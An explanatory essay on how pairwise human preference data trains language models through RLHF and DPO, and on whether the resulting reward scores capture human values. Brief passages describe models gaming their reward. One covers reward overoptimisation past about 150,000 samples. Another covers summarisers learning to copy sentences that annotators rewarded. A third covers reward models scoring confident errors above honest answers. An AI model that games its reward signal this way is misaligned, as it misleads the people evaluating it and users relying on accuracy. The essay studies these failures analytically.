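# Human preference data as a specification of values

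## How pairwise comparisons become a training target

Human preference data consists of people's choices between answers from an AI model. In each comparison, a developer shows an annotator a prompt and two candidate answers, and the annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a language model towards the kind of answer that annotators picked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers often describe the resulting model as aligned with "human preferences" or "human values", and tend to use the two phrases interchangeably. Whether they are interchangeable depends partly on what a comparison contains and how training uses it.

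### A single comparison

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes a test item in which the prompt asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other claims to have done the search, names a government website and explains the Electoral College at some length, but it wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs out of 538. Suppose an annotator sees this pair and chooses the long answer.

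The stored record then holds the prompt, the two texts and a mark showing which one the annotator chose, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have trusted the website, enjoyed the detail, or spotted the error and still thought a flawed explanation was more useful than none. The record also doesn't show how strong the preference was, so an arbitrary pick looks the same as a firm conviction. The model that later learns from the record receives nothing that identifies the annotator, who might be a constitutional lawyer or someone who has never voted. Annotators also have no way to record that both answers were bad. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown.

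Developers have often collected more than a binary choice and then discarded the extra detail. Bai and colleagues let annotators mark how strongly they preferred an answer, dropped every comparison at the weakest level, and gave the rest equal weight. Lambert reports that other projects also reduce graded judgments to a binary label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system for simulated robots and video games that did let people call two options equally good. The system left out of its database any pair they said they could not compare.

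### Turning choices into scores

The standard pipeline has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever it receives, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT inherited. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained the model to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

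Next, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, OpenAI took a copy of the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output one number for any prompt and answer.

The link between that number and the clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

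P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer A. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39; at 99% it is about 4.6. Training finds this gap by minimizing the average loss, where the loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. At a gap of 1.39, the loss is 0.22 for each vote for A and 1.61 for each vote for B, and no other gap gives a lower average loss when the votes split 80 to 20.

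The predictions depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of those scores would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Two bad answers to one prompt can get the same pair of scores as two excellent answers to another.

The 80% is also an estimate by the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator judge most comparisons, to save money, so most pairs have a single vote. The reward model can reach a probability only by generalising across similar pairs. An 80–20 pattern may then come from a steady minority of annotators, from people who would answer differently tomorrow, or from differences between the pairs that the model has not learned, and the fitted reward gap is 1.39 in every case.

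In the last stage the annotators drop out. The language model writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learnt from a limited range of text, and a language model under this pressure can drift into territory where the scores no longer track anyone's judgment. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, and the quantity to maximise becomes:

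average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. To test for the problem, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They optimised a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two gave roughly the same scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

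The developer's choice of β affects how often the trained model gives the minority's preferred answer, as well as how stable training is. The exact solution to this maximisation multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and A's reward is higher by 1.39, the gap that came from an 80–20 split. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives A four times as often as B, matching the annotators' split. With β at 0.1, the same votes produce odds of four to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the model almost never gives B.

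*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the same exact solution to remove the need for a separate reward model. Rearranged, the solution expresses an answer's reward in terms of the ratio between the trained model's probability for that answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. A developer can therefore adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the model currently has the order most wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute and is simpler to run than RLHF, and it matched or beat RLHF in tests on models of up to 6 billion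 parameters. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so any objection to reading comparisons as scores applies to it equally.

### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed placing items on a scale according to how often people judged one above another. He assumed that each judgment varies randomly around an underlying value. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1.39 in Bradley-Terry scores equals about 240 points on the Elo scale. In economics, Paul Samuelson introduced the related theory of revealed preference in 1938, which holds that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose, provided their choices are consistent. But shoppers live with what they buy, whereas the annotators for InstructGPT judged answers to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and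 colleagues concede that an annotator may misread what the user wanted.

Christiano and colleagues brought this into modern machine learning. They wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write down a formula for it. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to make each choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. With that assumption, an 80–20 split implies a score gap of 1.61 instead of 1.39, so the scores depend on the assumed error rate as well as on the votes.

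In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended this approach to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asking annotators to choose the best of four texts. They needed only 5,000 such choices to adjust the style of a passage. For summarising articles they used 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which would reward the model for copying. They warned that having the same pool of annotators evaluate the finished model shows only that training has fitted their judgments, not that those judgments capture what the researchers cared about.

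### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues assembled HH-RLHF, a dataset that other researchers have reused widely. Annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness half, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training for harmlessness has to treat the other reply as the better one.

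| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early assistant without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Most of the data came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of it. Anthropic chose annotators for the quality of their writing, did not screen them for agreement with its researchers, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

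The two halves of the data conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so they systematically favoured replies that raters following the other instruction had rejected. Training on a mixture of both removed most of the conflict, especially in larger models. But the conflict shows that a comparison's meaning depends heavily on the instruction the rater was given, which a bare record of "A over B" omits.

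### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. The most direct substitute is to have a language model make the comparisons. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and an AI judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that spread through the whole dataset.

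Written principles can guide the AI judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model choose which of two answers better fit a principle from a written list, called a constitution. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same. Anthropic at first used this method only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Instead of a general principle, a newer variant uses a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a model grades each answer against it.

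For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a judge, because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. This kind of training has grown fastest. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, training centred on large numbers of checkable problems, and reward models for general preferences were added only in the final stage. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert helped build, was trained on about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 checkable prompts.

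Companies do not disclose how much human comparison data goes into the leading commercial models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data as training material. That card and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 both have a section on crowd workers, which suggests that paid human work continues in some form. NVIDIA has combined human comparisons from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. Lambert writes that companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects large projects that start with AI feedback to add human feedback later. He knows the Allen Institute's practice first-hand and other laboratories' mainly through their reports. He says preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These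 are qualities that no program can check, and they include questions of value.

### The assumption in three parts

Anyone who treats a pooled score as a specification of values assumes that each annotator has a preference between the two answers, that the task captures that preference rather than a guess, a misreading or a shortcut, and that pooling the choices recovers what people value.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, find similar claims in the fields from which RLHF grew: that preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. Researchers who study preferences have not settled any of these claims. Some economists hold that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. Lambert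 and colleagues prefer to describe a reward model as a target for optimisation, without implying that it accurately represents human values.

Developers have made both the modest claim and the ambitious one. Bai and colleagues say they did not set out to define "helpful" or "harmless", yet a heading in their paper describes the results as "Alignment with Human Values". Ouyang and colleagues more carefully say that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and they explicitly decline to call these human values. They add that the researchers wrote the instructions and that OpenAI's customers, who were not representative of the public, supplied most of the prompts. On the modest reading, RLHF only has to predict what certain people would choose under certain instructions, so it can succeed even if all three claims are false.

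The election question shows how much the two readings can differ. When Bai and colleagues ran the pair through their reward models, the long, inaccurate answer scored far above the admission of ignorance. They note that a person wrote the bad answer, whereas the reward models had been trained only on model-written text, so this may be partly a failure to generalise. But it was the worst of several confident errors on their test, and in all of them the models scored a polished, subtly wrong answer above an honest, unhelpful one.

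## The case that comparisons are good evidence of what people value

Defenders of preference data argue that comparisons capture qualities nobody has managed to write down. They can admit that reward models sometimes score a confident error above an honest answer, but they hold that most errors in the comparisons are random, so more data and better-prepared annotators will reduce them.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

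A programmer rewarding the simulated backflip by formula would have had to decide how much height, rotation and a clean landing each count, and would probably have left something out. Text is also hard to score by formula. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote competent ones. There is no formula for which is better, but most readers will prefer one. He also argues that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so annotators can give useful feedback on answers they could not have written.

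Researchers did have formulas for some tasks. They often scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested ROUGE in an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. When annotators compared summaries from a model trained only by imitation, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained with human feedback, that fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Reward models trained on comparisons still matched the annotators 62% of the time.

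Annotators could instead score each answer separately. Ziegler and colleagues tried this first, with ratings from 1 to 10, and ran into several problems. Good annotators often used the scale differently, even when they would have ranked the texts in the same order. Scores drifted as the model improved, because annotators adjusted to the new standard. If most scores bunched around 7 or 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Comparisons avoid the first two problems, since both texts are on the screen and no scale is involved. In simulated tests, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

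The last part of the argument is that pooling judgments cancels out errors. Suppose one answer really is better, and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. A majority of three will pick it about 90% of the time, and larger groups do better still. Training a reward model has a similar effect even with one judgment per pair, because one careless judgment has little influence among thousands of sound ones on similar text. Stiennon and colleagues found some support for this. Their reward model got worse when they removed the judgments annotators felt least sure of, and it did not improve when they dropped the annotators who agreed least with the researchers. Both results make sense if the bad judgments were mostly random.

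Their reward models also learned more than surface features. Annotators made small edits to improve some summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. However, the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

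### InstructGPT's results

In the best-known early success, from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to compare answers from InstructGPT with answers from GPT-3, the model it was built on. The prompts came from customers who had supplied none of the training data. Annotators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

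Some of this gain came from the example answers that annotators wrote, not from comparisons. But 73% of the time, annotators preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate those examples, so the comparisons added a good deal.

A second group of annotators, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the annotators who had, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of the people who trained it. The researchers also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. All these people came through the same hiring firms, though, so the tests are weak evidence of how the wider public would have chosen.

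Some of the improvements were objective. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the model was supposed to use only the information in the prompt. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which annotators had preferred to the full GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The instructions to annotators probably had side effects too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

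### How often annotators agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Agreement in the early projects was higher than that, but far from unanimous.

| Project | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who did not | 77.3% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators | 72% |
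| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers who had discussed the pair | about 95% |

Agreement depended on how close the two options were. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest.

Defenders read these figures as a sign of noise. They think one summary usually is better, and people sometimes miss it or would choose differently on another day. The jump to 95% fits this view, since people tend to correct a slip once someone points it out, but it is not conclusive, because a colleague can also talk someone out of a real preference.

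Stiennon and colleagues also report a result that allows a rough test. For some pairs they had judgments from three annotators, and when they took the majority choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that people make their errors independently. Let q be the chance that a researcher is right, and p the chance that an annotator is. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

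q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.839

An annotator and a researcher agree under the same condition:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.824

At least two of three annotators will then be right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.918

So the majority should agree with a researcher this often:

(0.918 × 0.839) + (0.082 × 0.161) ≈ 0.78

The researchers measured 77%, close to the predicted 78%. The same value of p predicts that two annotators will agree 71% of the time, and the measured figure was 72%. The researchers' 73% comes from a different set of pairs and has a margin of error of four points, but any value within that margin gives a prediction between 77% and 79%.

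The rise from 72% to 77% with extra annotators suggests that many of the disputed pairs had an answer that people tended to favour. If everyone had instead agreed on 44% of the pairs and picked at random on the rest because they were so close, two people would still have agreed 72% of the time, on all of the 44% and half of the other 56%. But the majority of three random picks is still random, so extra annotators would have left the figure at 72%.

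The calculation cannot show that the minority were mistaken, because the numbers would be the same if 18% of people sincerely preferred the other summary in every pair. For these summaries, error is still more plausible than sincere disagreement because of how the researchers set up the task.

### Why summaries are a favourable case

Before they saw the original post, the annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could then check every claim in a summary against the post. They judged summaries by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Their instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post.

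The researchers also taught the annotators to judge summaries by the researchers' standard. New annotators saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some practice pairs, and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of pairs, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. So a "right" answer in the calculation above is one that is right by the researchers' standard.

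That is a reasonable standard for summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues describe deciding what makes a good summary as "fairly straightforward", but they do not say the same of every task. They say that where people disagree about how a model should behave, developers probably should not treat researchers' choices as the gold standard, and should hire annotators from the groups the technology affects.

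### A more modest defence

One can defend preference data without claiming that it captures human values. Lambert writes that people who work on RLHF mostly pursue "empirical alignment", meaning better performance on particular skills, and do not measure how well a model matches particular values. *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, states that human preferences are too varied and changeable for RLHF ever to be fully solved, but that RLHF is still useful because it addresses style and performance, not the full complexity of human values.

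Lambert thinks critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style" underrate style. In his example, someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is much the same, but many people would find the second reply easier to take. He also points out that a familiar story told in a new way can become a bestseller.

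He acknowledges that because many annotators like long answers, training towards their average preference tends to make models wordy, even for people who prefer short replies. He also cites a note from the team behind Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved their results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores.

This version of the case claims only that comparisons can improve style. It is hard to refute, largely because it leaves out the claim critics object to most, that comparisons specify people's values. But style and values are difficult to separate in practice. When annotators choose between a reply that comforts a frightened person and one that tells them to stop overthinking, they are partly judging how to treat people in distress.

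### Whether better annotation helps

Defenders also have recent evidence that developers can make preference data much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. The company used those 26 million to train reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method. On all seven benchmarks in the study, the best of these models beat every earlier open reward model, including models with 70 billion parameters.

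In an early version of the project, the researchers added 12 million unchecked pairs and got no improvement over the model they had started with. But language models had labelled much of the public data, so this result does not show that human judgments are unreliable.

To see what human checking contributed, the researchers had the same annotators check three similar batches of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score by 0.4 points, which is too small to mean much because reward models trained on the three batches before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points. When annotators also had a language model's notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed and how to judge it, the score rose by 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which required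 a search engine for factual claims and allowed help from AI models, the score rose by 3.2 points. In a related test, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points.

Careful human work improves reward models, at least on these benchmarks, but most of the improvement came from giving annotators better information and clearer instructions. An annotator who looks up the facts and applies a guideline is doing something closer to marking an exam than expressing a preference. This kind of work does well on the benchmarks because several of them test correctness or safety as well as what people like. Liu and colleagues also cite concurrent research in which larger datasets helped models learn objective preferences but not subjective ones. Many questions of value involve subjective preferences.

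### What the pioneers conceded

Ziegler and colleagues had good reason to warn about having a model judged by the same annotators who trained it. Annotators preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they also preferred the post's first three sentences, copied, to the human-written summaries 97% of the time.

This study's agreement figures fail the test that the later summarisation project passed. The task was to choose the best of four summaries. Two researchers made the same choice 61% of the time, and two annotators did so 46% of the time. If people erred independently, and their errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, researchers would be right about 77% of the time and annotators about 65%, and a researcher and an annotator would agree about 52% of the time. The measured figure was 38%, with a margin of error of five points. (The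 paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and annotators, but the appendix, which includes margins of error, gives it as the rate between two annotators.) On the simpler task of choosing the happiest continuation of a story, the same calculation predicts 47%, and the measured figure was 44%.

The most likely explanation is that the annotators judging summaries shared a standard that the researchers did not, which fits the suspicion that some of them were checking for copied sentences. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not have fixed this, because averaging only cancels errors that people make independently. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more judgments would overcome the ambiguity of the task. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree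 that both are flaws.

Ouyang and colleagues were equally open about whose preferences they had used. Their paid annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the customers who wrote the prompts had been admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Customers' interests could also conflict with those of their users, for example if a company wanted a model that kept users on its platform for as long as possible.

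They did not think choosing annotators more carefully would remove the problem. In their view, no one can train a single system that fits everyone's preferences at once or makes compromises everyone would endorse. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target when annotators disagree. If a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

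## The case that many labels do not record a stable preference

Pooling many judgments removes mistakes only when the mistakes are random. Suppose 80% of annotators truly prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% of all labels then flip at random. A keeps 90% of its 80% and gains 10% of B's 20%, so 74% of the labels favor A. The fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. A developer who knew the flip rate could recover the original 80%.

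Mistakes that lean one way do more damage than random ones. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to a longer response B. If 10% of those who prefer A choose B because its length makes it look thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, A gets 49.5% of the votes and the reward model learns to score B higher. Random mistakes at the same rate would have left A with 54%.

Critics of preference data argue that one-sided errors are common. Some add that on many questions annotators have no stable preference to get wrong.

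### Where the errors come from

Inattention is the most familiar reason that a label fails to record a stable preference. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In two of the pairs, one car crashed into a guardrail or ran a red light. The researchers kept only people who strongly preferred the good driving and said they were extremely confident, and 146 remained after their checks. This standard was strict, so the other 113 were not all careless. Careless clicks are mostly random, but a tired annotator who falls back on a shortcut, such as picking the longer text, will err in one direction.

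An answer's position on the screen can also affect the label. Suppose 10% of annotators always pick the answer on the left, and the rest split 80–20 in favour of answer A. A gets 82% of the votes if it is always on the left and 72% if it is always on the right. Shuffling the positions turns this one-sided error into a random one, and A gets 77%. Developers can't shuffle length or tone in the same way, because these are part of the answers.

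Wording changes judgments even when the facts stay the same. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently depending on whether they read about survival rates or the matching death rates. Annotators may also interpret vague criteria differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in the conference paper *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each annotator twice would not expose the difference, because each applies their own reading consistently.

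Annotators' beliefs about the system also affect their choices. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs by showing one group a video of a car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

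Finally, people may judge the outcome or the quality of the decisions. Research on robots and games has usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this is often wrong. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its total, so the first clip has the higher total. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

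Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = value of the start − (rewards in the clip + value of the end)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best possible actions would collect from there. A clip's regret is the value of its starting position minus the sum of the reward collected during the clip and the value of its final position. Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while a clip of two steps away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Total reward doesn't distinguish the clips, because it is −2 in both. In a simple grid-based task, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and systems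 trained using regret behaved more as people wanted.

The two measures agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. If it continues, a clarifying question may have little value by itself but lead to a much better answer later. A developer who is wrong about which measure annotators use will then learn the wrong scores, even if the annotators make no mistakes.

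### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimates the share of unreliable labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Items | Suspect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
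| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The researchers used Cleanlab, a software tool that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction. They did not ask anyone to judge the items again. This method cannot distinguish a slip from a minority opinion. It can also miss an error that most annotators share, because the model learns to make the same error.

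The 39% error rate for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, is probably too high. If that share of labels were random errors, two annotators who held the same view would agree only about 52% of the time, barely more than chance. Pan and colleagues count almost exactly twice as many items as the dataset's roughly 162,000 comparisons, and they study reward models that score one answer at a time, so they probably labelled each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. But annotators can rightly prefer a mediocre answer to a terrible one and reject it in favour of an excellent one. A model that scores each answer without the alternative will flag many comparisons that annotators got right.

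Pan and colleagues also assume that a true preference exists for every item and that the label either matches it or does not. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have such a preference.

### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often barely correlated. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion on several issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a good deal.

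In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often work out a preference while answering a question, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In experiments he had published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but bid more for the one they had rejected. A preference constructed this way still shows what the person weighed at the time, but a different question might have led them to weigh something else.

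Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but expect more trouble with unfamiliar or value-laden questions. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing tasks that annotators misread. In their view, only genuine preferences are ready to be pooled or used to tailor models to different people.

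### The same answer scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same.

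One person had scored a model's reply to "Hello", a standard greeting and offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another had given 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues called the greeting scores a non-attitude. They called the Kanye West scores a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified all 44 pairs this way:

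| Kind of exchange | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Task error | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The task errors included high scores for replies that merely repeated the user's message.

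The researchers selected the 44 pairs for having inconsistent scores, so these figures do not show how often people lack a preference. In the wider set of 683 pairs, 80% of the scores were less than 15 points apart. The pattern in the table also follows partly from the method. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and the researchers thought nobody could about a greeting. Only four pairs involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of them as a non-attitude. The examples are better evidence that people score small talk erratically than that they have no views on moral questions.

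The scores may also have depended on what else was on the screen. In PRISM, people saw up to four models' answers to their opening message, then two answers from one model in each later turn. The same plain greeting might get 100 beside three bad replies and 10 beside three charming ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, answer and model, but not the other answers shown. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the slider makes an individual's scores noisier because using it takes more thought than a simple ranking.

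Some of the repeated ratings may come from the same turn, since a model can give the same answer twice, word for word, and the matching process did not require the two ratings to come from separate turns. In one pair, a user thanks the model for its advice and it replies that it was happy to give tips on investing. The user rated one copy of the reply 100 and the other 50. It seems unlikely that the same person had that exact exchange twice, so the copies probably appeared side by side. If so, the difference in scores reflects how the user handled a duplicate rather than a change of mind.

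Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, which the researchers apparently matched by prompt alone. That set would include different answers to the same prompt, and a 15-point gap between two such answers may just mean that the annotator preferred one.

### The same request in different words

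The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. On those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

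The averages help to separate random error from error that leans one way.

| Requests in the pair | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

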